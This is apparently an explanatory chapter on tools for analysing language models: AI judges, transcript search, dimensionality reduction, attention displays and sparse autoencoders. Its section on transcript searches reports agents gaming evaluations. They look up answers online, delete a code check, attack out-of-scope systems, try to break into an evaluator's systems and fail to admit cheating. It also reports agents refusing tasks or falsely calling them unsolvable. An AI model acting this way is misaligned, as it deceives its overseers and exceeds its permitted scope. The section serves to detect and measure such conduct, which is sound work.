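Measuring a model's accuracy on a slice requires correct answers to compare against, and most chatbot prompts don't have just one correct answer. Developers often use an AI judge instead, a language model asked to rate the output of other models. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) presents a Google tool for exploring such ratings. The judge reads a prompt, a reply from a new model, A, and a reply from a baseline model, B. It chooses a rating such as "A is much better" and writes a short reason.

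The software turns the ratings into numbers from 1.5 for "A is much better" to −1.5 for "B is much better", and averages several ratings of the same pair. A wins if the average is above 0.3, B wins if it is below −0.3, and otherwise it is a tie. For example, if four ratings are "A is better" (1.0) and two are "B is better" (−1.0), the average is 0.33 and A wins. If one of those two had been "B is much better", the average would be 0.25 and the result a tie. Small changes in the ratings can therefore change a model's win rate. Users can also look at the full distribution of scores.

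LLM Comparator lets the user break down the win rate by prompt category, such as coding or email writing, much like slicing accuracy by genre. It also groups the judge's reasons. One model condenses them into bullet points, and another suggests headings such as "is more concise". The software assigns each bullet point to every heading whose embedding is similar enough to its own, then counts how often each heading appears when A wins and when B wins.

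In a study with six Google employees, one participant noticed that their model answered a coding prompt with only code, while the baseline also explained the code. The participant filtered for coding prompts, found several similar cases, and then saw that "Provide clear explanations" appeared much more often when the baseline won. The three displays, including the replies themselves, were consistent with each other.

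The grouped reasons would be weaker evidence on their own. The judge generated them to go with its rating, so they may not reflect what determined it, just as a model's written reasoning may leave out a hint that changed its answer. LLM Comparator also summarises only the reasons on the winning side, so if four of six ratings favour A, the summary leaves out the reasons for preferring B.

Users of LLM Comparator can measure some properties without a judge by writing a short rule, such as one that counts words or detects bulleted lists, and applying it to every reply. These rules also help users check the judge, because AI judges tend to prefer longer replies. If model A wins mostly when its reply is longer, the win rate may reflect length more than quality. Averaging more ratings from the same judge won't remove that bias. One participant checked the judge by hiding its scores and guessing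 them from the replies.

Two models' replies will also differ a little by chance. *Token Signatures of Code* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures this by training a decision tree, a simple classifier made of yes-or-no rules, to tell which of two models wrote a piece of code from how often words such as "print" occur in it. Accuracy near 50% means that the tree can't tell them apart. The researchers ran each of ten models twice with identical prompts so they could also compare a model with itself. Someone using LLM Comparator could do the same by entering two sets of replies from one model. If one set clearly "wins" in a category, its lead shows how large a difference can arise from chance and the judge's noise alone.

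### Searching transcripts with a question

Reading every transcript of an agent's runs is rarely possible. A single transcript can have hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*. It introduces Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce for searching large collections of transcripts. Inspect Scout is a similar open-source tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the software developer Meridian Labs. In both tools, the user asks a question in plain words, and an AI judge answers it for each transcript. The transcripts with a "yes" answer form a slice.

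AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* calls such a search a scanner. Ready-made scanners include one for refusals and one for signs that a model knows it is being tested. A new scanner can be a single question. Meridian Labs gives the example of asking whether a model appears to solve a task in a way misaligned with the user's intent, but warns that this question is too simple to be a good prompt.

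Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, show how to develop a better slice. They investigated why a model had done unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises that require the agent to find a hidden string of text called a flag. They read some of the transcripts and saw that the agent sometimes declined to take key steps because they were "too dangerous". A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few more cases but missed clear refusals that were worded differently. So they asked a judge to sort whole transcripts into four categories: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, an indirect refusal, and a persistent refusal.

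At first the judge sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of grading it, so the researchers had to clarify its role in the prompt. Some models also gave up by claiming that the exercise was unsolvable, and the researchers widened the definition of "indirect refusal" to include this. A wider definition can raise the measured refusal rate even if the models haven't changed, so two rates are comparable only if the judge used the same definition for both.

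The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a more elaborate judge to look for cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the steps:

1. The software gives three models the transcript, the agent's score and the intended solution, together with a list of known ways to cheat. Each entry on the list has examples of what counts and what doesn't, and there is an "other" category for anything new.
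2. Each model names the categories that apply, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages.
3. The software averages the confidence scores and counts a case if the average is at least 5.

Three scores of 8, 4 and 3 therefore just meet the cut-off, while 7, 4 and 3 do not. A higher cut-off would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real cases. Judges sometimes report things that are not in the transcript, and the message numbers let a person check these reports quickly. CAISI also found that including the intended solution made the judge more reliable, probably because a shortcut is hard to recognise without knowing that solution.

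Docent can also propose slices. In an example from Transluce's *Docent Agent*, a judge names the main failures in each run, and the software groups them into categories and subcategories until each is specific enough for a developer to act on. This is slice discovery for transcripts, and the results of Johnson and colleagues are a reason for caution, because a neat category of failures doesn't show how often the agent succeeds in the same situation. Filtering can cause the same problem. Transluce's *Search and clustering* demonstrates a search for faults in the agent's environment that starts by keeping only the failed runs. This finds faults quickly, but if they occur just as often in successful runs, they may not have caused the failures. Transluce no longer recommends that page's method as the main one. In the newer method, described in *Analysis Plans*, a judge can answer the same question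 about each transcript separately before a later step groups the answers.

### How the judge's errors distort the rate

A judge can miss real cases and raise false alarms. If π is the true rate of some behaviour, the rate the judge reports will on average be

reported rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of clean transcripts that it does not flag. The table shows three made-up examples.

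| True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rate | Share of flagged transcripts that are real cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 90% | 98% | 2.9% | 31% |
| 20% | 90% | 98% | 19.6% | 92% |
| 20% | 70% | 100% | 14% | 100% |

The judge is the same in the first two rows. Its reported rate is almost exactly right for a common behaviour but three times the true rate for a rare one. In the last row, the judge never raises a false alarm, but the reported rate is still much too low.

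People can remove false alarms by reading the flagged transcripts, but this doesn't recover the missed cases. Estimating those requires reading a random sample of the transcripts that the judge did not flag. Suppose a judge flags 50 of 1,000 transcripts and 40 of them turn out to be real cases. A reader then checks 100 of the other 950 and finds 2 real cases. That suggests about 19 missed cases among the 950, so the true rate is around 5.9%, not 4%. This estimate is rough, since 2 in 100 is compatible with anywhere from 5 to 67 missed cases. Even if the reader had found none, there could be up to about 28 missed cases.

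Errors can also make two models look different when they aren't. If both cheat in 10% of runs, but the judge catches 90% of cases for one model and 60% for the other, it will report 9% and 6%. This could happen if one model explains its actions and the other doesn't, or if the judge is related to one of the models, because judges sometimes favour output from models like themselves.

Dubois and colleagues checked their refusal scanner against 400 transcripts that a researcher had labelled, and it chose the right one of four categories 99% of the time. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, though, and the same judge might do far worse on subtle cheating. They also revised a definition after looking at the errors, then checked the new version against the same transcripts rather than fresh data. Their open questions include how many labelled transcripts such a check needs and how much a judge's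 reliability drops on long transcripts.

### What transcript searches found in 2025 and 2026

AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from October 2025, examines 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises by agents based on nine models, looking for behaviour that pass rates don't show. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's filter for policy violations in 30%. Several gave up easily, stating in about 30% of their messages that the task couldn't be solved with the information provided. These agents' low pass rates partly reflect unwillingness or giving up early, so they may underestimate what the models could do with more encouragement.

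Cheating, by contrast, makes a model look more capable than it is. In late 2025 CAISI searched its old transcripts for cheating and had people confirm every successful case it reported. On Cybench, GPT-5 had solved exercises three times by finding the answers online, and o3 had done so once. On a benchmark of 498 software repairs, o4-mini had passed five by cheating, for example by removing a check from the code instead of fixing the fault. In another exercise, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but instead sent the server random data until it stopped responding.

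These numbers are small, and CAISI concluded that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. In one comparison, all 14 models tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none guessed right. CAISI warns that its judge may have missed cases and that the models did not all attempt the same tasks equally often, so the counts are a poor basis for ranking the models.

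By July 2026, AISI had found cheating in every model it checked for it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action that the rules forbid or that is outside the scope of the task. None of the prompts encouraged it. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems that were not part of the exercise. In one case, AISI had made a setup error that left an exercise impossible to solve. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

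AISI gives the rates only in a chart. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the judge may miss some attempts. It estimated the share missed by running the judge on examples of cheating that people had already identified. Those examples are probably easier to spot, so the true share could be higher. If the judge caught 70% of attempts and raised no false alarms, a reported 14.1% would mean a true rate of about 20%.

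The comparison between models is less certain than the finding that all of them tried to cheat. One genuine attempt per model establishes that finding, but a ranking requires the judge to be equally sensitive to cheating by each model. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the judge may have had less evidence for those two. Asking the models could not replace reading the transcripts, because they didn't consistently admit to cheating. When asked, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

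## Maps of embeddings and displays of attention

A user can select a slice of the data in LIT by drawing a loop around a cluster in the embedding plot. The plot shows at most three dimensions, while a sentence embedding from BERT has 768, so it leaves out most of the data in each embedding. Tenney and colleagues offer two methods for reducing the number of dimensions, principal component analysis (PCA) and UMAP. They distort the data in different ways, so what a cluster means can depend on which method produced it.

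### How PCA and UMAP draw a map

PCA looks for the directions in which the embeddings vary most. The software subtracts the average embedding from each one, then finds the direction *w*₁ along which the results are most spread out. Of all the directions at right angles to *w*₁, *w*₂ is the one with the most spread, and *w*₃ follows in the same way. The centred embedding *x* then gets the coordinates

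(*w*₁ · *x*, *w*₂ · *x*, *w*₃ · *x*)

The plot works like a shadow. For any two embeddings,

(true distance)² = (distance in the plot)² + (distance in the directions left out)²

PCA can therefore draw two sentences too close together, but never too far apart, so groups that overlap in the plot may still differ in the other 765 directions. Suppose sarcasm shifts the embeddings along a direction that accounts for 1% of the variation, while topic and sentence length account for much more. The plot will then show topic and length, with the sarcastic reviews scattered among the rest.

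UMAP tries to keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it and gives much less weight to longer distances. *UMAP* (2018), the paper that introduced the method, defines the similarity of point *j* to point *i* as

*v*(*j* | *i*) = exp(−(*d*ᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the two embeddings, ρᵢ is the distance from *i* to its nearest neighbour, and σᵢ is a scale that the software sets separately for each point. The software calculates similarities only for each point's few nearest neighbours, 15 by default. It then moves the points on the plot until their similarities there match the calculated ones as well as possible.

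A UMAP plot loses information about density because UMAP scales distances separately for each point. If a point's neighbours are at distances 1 and 2 in one cluster, and 10 and 20 in a looser one, the similarities are the same and the two clusters appear about equally dense. The axes also have no meaning, unlike those of a PCA plot, which are definite directions in the embeddings. A UMAP plot could therefore be rotated without losing information.

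Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed earlier evaluations and concluded that UMAP and its older relative t-SNE are good for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, while PCA is better for judging how far apart or how dense the clusters are. They also checked 136 papers on visual analytics. Of the four common methods, UMAP had the highest ratio of misuse to use, and 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Three of the twelve practitioners they interviewed said they used UMAP partly because reviewers might criticise anything else.

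### Why a cluster is only a hypothesis

These maps can mislead even when used to find clusters. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that any well-clustered t-SNE plot could also have come from data with almost no clustering. The proof uses the fact that adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged.

Suppose sentences in the same group are 1 apart and sentences in different groups are 2 apart. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 4 to 101 and 104, so the new distances are about 10.05 and 10.20. Distances between groups are now about 1.5% larger than distances within them, instead of 100% larger, yet t-SNE can draw the same two separate clusters. UMAP has a similar weakness because its formula subtracts ρᵢ, the distance from point i to its nearest neighbour, from each of that point's distances. If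 every distance rises by 100, so does ρᵢ, and the subtraction cancels the change. The groups are present in both datasets, since the order of the neighbours is the same, but the plot doesn't show how weak they are.

UMAP also has a random element. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports up to 1,000 runs on each of 31 datasets with the default settings. On one dataset, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. On another, the points came from a single round cloud with no clusters, but UMAP drew nearly the same patches of higher and lower density every time. Rerunning UMAP therefore exposes some false patterns but makes others look more convincing. Adding 1% to 5% random noise to the data before each run, then combining the plots, reduced the false patches without much harm to the rest.

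Points that appear close together in a plot can represent dissimilar activations. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) reports that some outliers nearly overlapped in a UMAP plot of LLaMa's activations but had little similarity when the full activations were compared.

A visible cluster is a reason to look further. The user can read its members, measure the distances between them in the full embeddings, and see whether new examples of the same kind appear in the same place. A Google study of BERT shows both this kind of check and how badly an unchecked pattern can mislead.

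### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied what single neurons in BERT's last layer represent, where a neuron is one of the 768 numbers in the activation. The usual method is to run many sentences through the model, pick the ten that give the neuron its highest values, and look for something those sentences share. Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning until they changed the dataset.

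| Source of the sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
| --- | --- |
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask for the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | A character takes out an object, such as a business card |

The model was the same each time. Someone who looked only at the Quora questions would probably have called 221 a "song meaning" neuron.

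To see how common this was, the researchers had two people examine each group of ten sentences without knowing how it had been chosen. Both found a pattern for 80% of the 25 neurons but for only 14% of 29 groups of random sentences, so they were not merely imagining patterns. But they also found one for 82% of 33 *random directions*, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons. A convincing set of top examples is therefore no evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

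Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. Each dataset covers only a small part of the language, so the sentences that most activate a neuron come from different regions of the embedding space in different datasets. Sentences that lie close together also tend to share a topic, whatever the neuron encodes. Finally, some people see patterns more readily than others. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per group of sentences, and another found 1.6.

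The initial evidence for the first cause was a UMAP plot in which the four datasets formed separate clusters. To test the hypothesis without relying on the plot, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier on the full embeddings, and it told the datasets apart with high accuracy.

Some directions did keep their meaning. The researchers divided each dataset into five equal groups by a neuron's value and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. For 0.8% of the neuron–token pairs, the count rose steadily across the groups in all four datasets, and for another 0.8% it fell steadily in all four. If the order of the groups were random, a consistent rise or fall would happen about once in 100 million pairs. The tokens included "can", "is" and "god". Top examples are a poor way to find such trends because they cover only the extreme end of the scale, where a sentence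 usually involves several concepts at once.

Later researchers have tried to avoid the problem by choosing neurons and data more carefully. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) focuses on neurons that promote one particular next token, which are more likely to behave consistently. It takes each neuron's top examples from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. This is a better test than using one dataset, although the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur.

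### Looking up similar training examples

The software can also search the full embeddings for the examples nearest to a given one, which avoids the distortions of a map. Tenney and colleagues used this search to investigate a mistake made by T5, a Google model that writes text, after it had been trained on summaries of news articles.

Tenney and colleagues used LIT's scalar plot to pick a summary with a middling score, which contained the faulty phrase "alastair cook was replaces as captain by former captain". Another module showed a probability of 28.7% for the token "by" at that point, so the model was fairly likely to continue this way. They then searched the training data for the 25 examples whose T5 embeddings were closest to this one's. In those examples, "captain" appeared 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" 3 times. They conclude that the training data gave the model a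 strong tendency towards the faulty phrase.

This is a plausible source of the mistake, but the search was bound to favour it. When a model writes about a cricket captain, its embeddings will be similar to those of other articles about captains, so "captain" would be common among the neighbours even if they had nothing to do with the mistake. It would be better to compare the 25 neighbours with other sports articles. If "former" is just as common in those, the neighbours aren't unusual. The direct test is to retrain the model without the neighbours and see whether the phrase disappears. That takes far more work than a click, and the paper doesn't report doing it.

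### Tracing replies to training text today

Searching for exact wording is now practical on a much larger scale. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the research institute Ai2 that compares a model's reply with all of the model's training text. This is possible because Ai2 publishes the training data of its OLMo models. The data for the largest model in the paper contains 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens.

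The tool takes these steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the reply that also appears word for word in the training text and isn't part of a longer match.
2. It keeps the most unusual matches, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the reply. For a typical reply of 458 tokens, that means 23 matches.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match.
4. It ranks the documents by how many words they share with the prompt and the reply as a whole.

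To find matches quickly, the tool uses an index that lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. Because the list is sorted, each comparison halves the part left to search, so searching 4.6 trillion positions takes about 42 comparisons. The whole process took an average of 4.46 seconds per reply.

A match counts as unusual if the product of its tokens' frequencies is small. For three tokens that each make up 1% of the text, the product is one in a million. For two tokens that each make up 0.001%, it is one in ten billion, so the shorter match ranks higher. Ranking matches this way produced more relevant documents than keeping the longest matches.

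In one example, the model writes that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". The user can click on this phrase, open one of the training documents that contain it, and often find the web page the document came from. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output, or even as support for it. The model might have written the same words even if that document had not been in the training data.

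In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) tried the tool on a newer model that Ai2 had released that month. He asked for a short biography of himself, and the model invented two jobs for him. The tool returned documents with phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", none of which had anything to do with him. Willison quotes the announcement, in which Ai2 promised that users could see what the model was doing and why. His example is hard to reconcile with that promise, because the tool found stock phrases but not the source of the false claims, if there was one.

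Exact matching also fails when the model changes the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code snippets with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which often have nothing to rename. It did much worse than a rival method on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because each new name broke the text into shorter matches that many documents shared.

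Influence functions come closer to showing cause by using gradients to estimate how much each training document shaped a particular answer, but they take too much computation to run on trillions of tokens. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty instead sampled about 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents behind Olmo 3 and added up the estimates by category. Literature was the category most closely tied to the model's answers on SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning.

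The researchers then made the model "unlearn" the most influential documents in that category. Its score on the test fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. This is much better evidence than similarity or matching text, since they changed the model and measured the result. But it explains a general ability, and a user still can't find out in a few seconds which documents led a chatbot to write one odd sentence.

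### How attention displays work

Attention displays show the weights that each head computes from its queries and keys and then uses to mix the tokens' values.

A made-up attention head has keys of length 4, so it divides each dot product of a query and a key by √4 = 2 before the softmax. The query here comes from "her", the last token of "The nurse rushed her", and the table leaves out "her" itself.

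| Token | Query · key | Weight | Length of the value | Weight × length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 4 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| nurse | 2 | 0.24 | 3 | 0.73 |
| rushed | 0 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |

A display of the weights would draw a thick line from "her" to "The". But the value at "The" is close to zero, so almost everything the head passes on comes from "nurse". The weight is an exact part of the calculation, but a token's contribution also depends on its value.

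BertViz, the 2019 tool for BERT and GPT-2, has three views:

- The head view draws lines between the tokens of a sentence, and a heavier line means a larger weight. The user picks a layer and one or more heads.
- The model view shows a small picture for every head in every layer, so the user can spot unusual ones and enlarge them.
- The neuron view shows how one head arrives at its weights. It displays the query and key as rows of coloured cells, multiplies them cell by cell, and adds up the products.

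All three work on one sentence at a time. A head that links "her" to "nurse" might attend to people, to the subject of the sentence, or just to the second word, and more attention lines for the same sentence won't show which.

AttentionViz, a 2023 tool, covers many sentences at once. As Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe this approach, it places the queries and keys from many examples in one shared map. A query that lies near a group of keys should give those tokens large weights. The geometry behind this is

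|*q* − *k*|² = |*q*|² + |*k*|² − 2 *q* · *k*

For vectors of equal length, a smaller distance means a larger dot product and so a larger attention weight. When the lengths differ, distance is a less reliable guide to the weight. The map also has the usual problems of reducing many dimensions to two or three, so a cluster in it is again only a hypothesis.

### Does attention explain a prediction?

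By 2019 researchers often presented attention weights as explanations of what a model had relied on. Jain and Wallace challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They ran two tests on recurrent networks that use attention to combine the words of a text before making a prediction.

"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and found that the correlation was often weak. It also kept the trained model fixed, searched for very different attention weights that gave nearly the same prediction, and often found them. The paper argued that if a model would make the same prediction while attending to other words, the original weights don't explain that prediction.

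Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). Their main objection was that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately from the part of the network that computes them, so a trained model might never produce the altered weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained entire models to give similar predictions with different attention weights. They then used the weights from both kinds of model, ordinary and altered, in a simpler network that processes each word without its context. The ordinary weights helped this network more, which suggests that they contain information about which words matter.

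They objected less to the comparison with gradients, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reports that they partly agreed with it. But that comparison was never decisive, because salience methods also disagree with one another. A mismatch between attention and gradients therefore doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

Much of the dispute is about what "explanation" means, as *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) also notes. Suppose "brilliant" and "moving" have identical values in a film review. Shifting attention weight from one word to the other then doesn't change the output. Attention therefore fails as an explanation if an explanation must be the only possible account of the prediction. If it only has to be one of several correct accounts, either set of weights can qualify, since the model could have used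 either word.

*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which Serrano and Smith removed tokens in order of importance and measured how soon the model's decision changed. Ranking tokens by attention combined with its gradient worked better than ranking by attention alone. Attention weights therefore contain useful information but are not a good measure of importance by themselves.

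In a large transformer, an attention weight shows only which position one head took information from. It doesn't show what the information was or whether later layers used it. It also doesn't show which word the information originally came from, because earlier layers have already moved information between positions. HeadVis gives a clear example of this last problem.

### HeadVis: choosing a head and reading it

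HeadVis is an Anthropic tool for studying individual attention heads across a large body of text. Luger and colleagues published it in May 2026 with four case studies from Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the company's smaller models.

The user begins with a scatter plot in which each point is an attention head. Each axis can show the layer or one of several measurements, and the heads with extreme values are often the easiest to understand. One measurement is the induction score. An induction head helps a model repeat earlier text. If "A B" appeared earlier and the model has just read "A" again, the head attends to the earlier "B", which is then a good guess for the next token. The induction score is the head's average attention weight on pairs of tokens that fit this pattern.

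After choosing a head, the user sees passages with each token coloured by its largest attention weight, and hovering over a token shows where that attention goes. One head was unusual because it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" hadn't appeared earlier, so the head couldn't be copying in the ordinary way.

To find the reason, HeadVis splits the attention score into contributions from features. Suppose the activation at the query token is roughly a sum of features *f*ᵢ with strengths *a*ᵢ, and at the key token a sum of features *g*ⱼ with strengths *b*ⱼ. Then

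*q* · *k* ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢ *b*ⱼ (*W*_Q *f*ᵢ) · (*W*_K *g*ⱼ)

where *W*_Q and *W*_K are the head's weights for making queries and keys. Each term is one pair of features, so the user can see which pair raised the score most. For "gleam", it was a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, paired with one for a line break after an "ee" sound. A similar calculation for the head's output showed that it simply copied the line break. The head was an induction head that matched rhymes instead of identical words.

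### One head with three behaviours

The next head came from earlier research on how the model tracks line width. It attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model determine the current line's length. Luger and colleagues found two more behaviours on ordinary text. The model's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. It does the same within long words, for example attending from "ability" back to "interpret".

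These could still have been one behaviour if the head represented the three kinds of token similarly. So the team ran PCA on the head's queries, keys and outputs, and coloured the points by simple rules about the tokens that didn't depend on the PCA. All three plots had separate clusters for the three behaviours. Luger and colleagues regard PCA as a way to form hypotheses, because a difference that is obvious in the plot may have no effect on the attention score. Here the clusters agreed with what they had seen in the text, which makes it fairly likely that the head has three unrelated behaviours. A stronger test, which nobody has done yet, would be to split the head into three and check that together they reproduce the original.

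Both the attention patterns and the features suggested a simple rule covering the years 1000 to 1999. The team then tried the years one by one in a fixed prompt and found that the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They do not explain the cut-off. Testing only 1776, 1848 and 1945 would not have shown that the rule was wrong.

Another head had also seemed to have one narrow function. Earlier work had found that it helped the model choose answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in ordinary text were such questions. PCA didn't help, because the points formed one continuous cloud. The features suggested that the head more generally finds content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single behaviour, but they aren't convinced, because they looked at only a handful of examples and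 their description was too vague to test on the rest.

### The head that picks the foreign city

The last head attended mostly between names of places and people. In one passage about basketball, it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known as a player for the Nets. That suggested the head might attend between things that *don't* belong together. When the team typed in their own sentences, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, who did play for Real Madrid.

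They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed they were all in one country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

The head's weights explain this. After subtracting the averages, the team measured the cosine similarity between each country's query and each city's key, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The average was −0.47 for a country and its own cities, and 0.01 for a country and other cities. In the activations from which the head computes its queries and keys, the average for a country and its own cities was +0.17. The head reverses the sign of this similarity, so it suppresses attention from a country to its own cities.

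This is strong evidence about sentences of that kind, but all 185 sentences have the same structure. In ordinary text the pattern was much less clear. In one passage the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. No display of the words could have explained that weight.

The passage was about a trip to Zambia and had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. Another head had copied information about Zambia from that name to the position of "a". The head under study was therefore responding to a Zambian feature stored at an unrelated word, and Ivory Coast was the country that didn't fit.

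To test this, the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it fell to 0.10. When they tried the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27, so about three quarters of the drop to 0.08 would also have happened with a typical country unrelated to Zambia. The best evidence for the mechanism is the difference between 0.08 and 0.27, and something else about Ivory Coast must account for much of the original 0.87. Luger and colleagues describe their account of this head as partial.

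### Narrow tasks and ordinary text

In both cases where earlier research had linked a head to one task, the head did more than that task on ordinary text. Luger and colleagues conclude that behaviour on the full range of data rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. They studied only a few heads, chosen because they were interesting, so their results don't show how often this mismatch occurs. But the BERT study had found much the same thing five years earlier, with different methods and a very different model.

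Acting on the narrow description is risky. An engineer who switched off the "line width" head to study line breaks could also disturb how the model processes years and long words, and might then mistakenly attribute a drop in performance to line width.

Looking only at ordinary text has the opposite weakness. It can show what else a head does, but it may not show exactly when the head does it. The large dataset revealed the three behaviours of the line-width head but not the limit at 1986, and it would probably not have revealed the rule about foreign cities. The team found the limit and the rule by writing controlled inputs.

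Outsiders can do some of this themselves. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that Neuronpedia had added HeadVis for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. Its Head Finder ranks heads by the same kind of measurement. In a small Qwen model with 192 heads, they used it to find an induction head that helps the model repeat the beetle name *Glenea anticepunctata*.

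Testing a hypothesis takes more work. Anthropic's public code, *headvis*, includes the displays, but users have to write the part that runs their own model on new sentences, a job the company suggests giving to Claude. Splitting a score into features also requires a trained set of features for the model. The code lets users browse weaker examples as well as the strongest, which should help with the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. But all of Neuronpedia's HeadVis pages use one collection of text, a version of the Pile, so a head may still behave differently in a long conversation or an agent's run.

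## Feature pages and attribution graphs

Tools such as HeadVis work with features because single neurons are hard to interpret. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as neuron 221 did in BERT. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, superposition: a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

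A made-up model with two neurons could represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart, with sarcasm at (1, 0), food at (−0.5, 0.87) and sport at (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron has the same value for food and sport, so no simple label fits it. But the three directions are still distinct, and a method that looks for directions can find them.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a model's recorded activations, while the model itself stays unchanged. It converts an activation *h* into a much longer list *z*, with one number per feature, and then tries to rebuild *h* from that list:

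*z* = *f*(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc)

*ĥ* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

The function *f* sets negative values to zero. Each column of *W*_dec is the direction of one feature, and *z*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* at this token. The list *z* is often at least 32 times as long as *h*, according to Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on the tool of that name. That would mean about 25,000 features for one layer of the smallest GPT-2. Training minimises

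loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σᵢ |*z*ᵢ|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero for any given token. Suppose the made-up model's activation is (−1, 1.73), twice the food direction. Strengths of 0, 2 and 0 for sarcasm, food and sport reconstruct it exactly. So do strengths of 1, 3 and 1, because the three directions add up to zero. The second term is 2λ for the first set of strengths and 5λ for the second, so training favours the first, which uses only the food feature. Some versions drop this term and keep only the *k* strongest features.

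The training loss has no term for what a feature means, so someone still has to work out what each feature responds to. Feature pages are designed to help with this.

### What a Neuronpedia page contains

Neuronpedia is an open-source website created by Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer. Each feature has its own page, and one of these Neuronpedia pages has the following contents:

| Part of the page | Contents for this feature |
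| --- | --- |
| Automatic description | "references to Texas and its cultural identifiers" |
| Top-activating texts, with the feature's strength | "Tex" in "Tex-Mex" (29.2), "Texan" (28.3) and "Texarkana" (26.0) |
| Promoted tokens | "icans", "icion", "Mex", "istani" |
| Activation density | 0.039%, or about one token in 2,600 |

To find the promoted tokens, the software compares the feature's direction with the numbers the model uses to score each possible next token. This skips the layers between the feature and the output, so the list is usually more informative for features near the end of the model.

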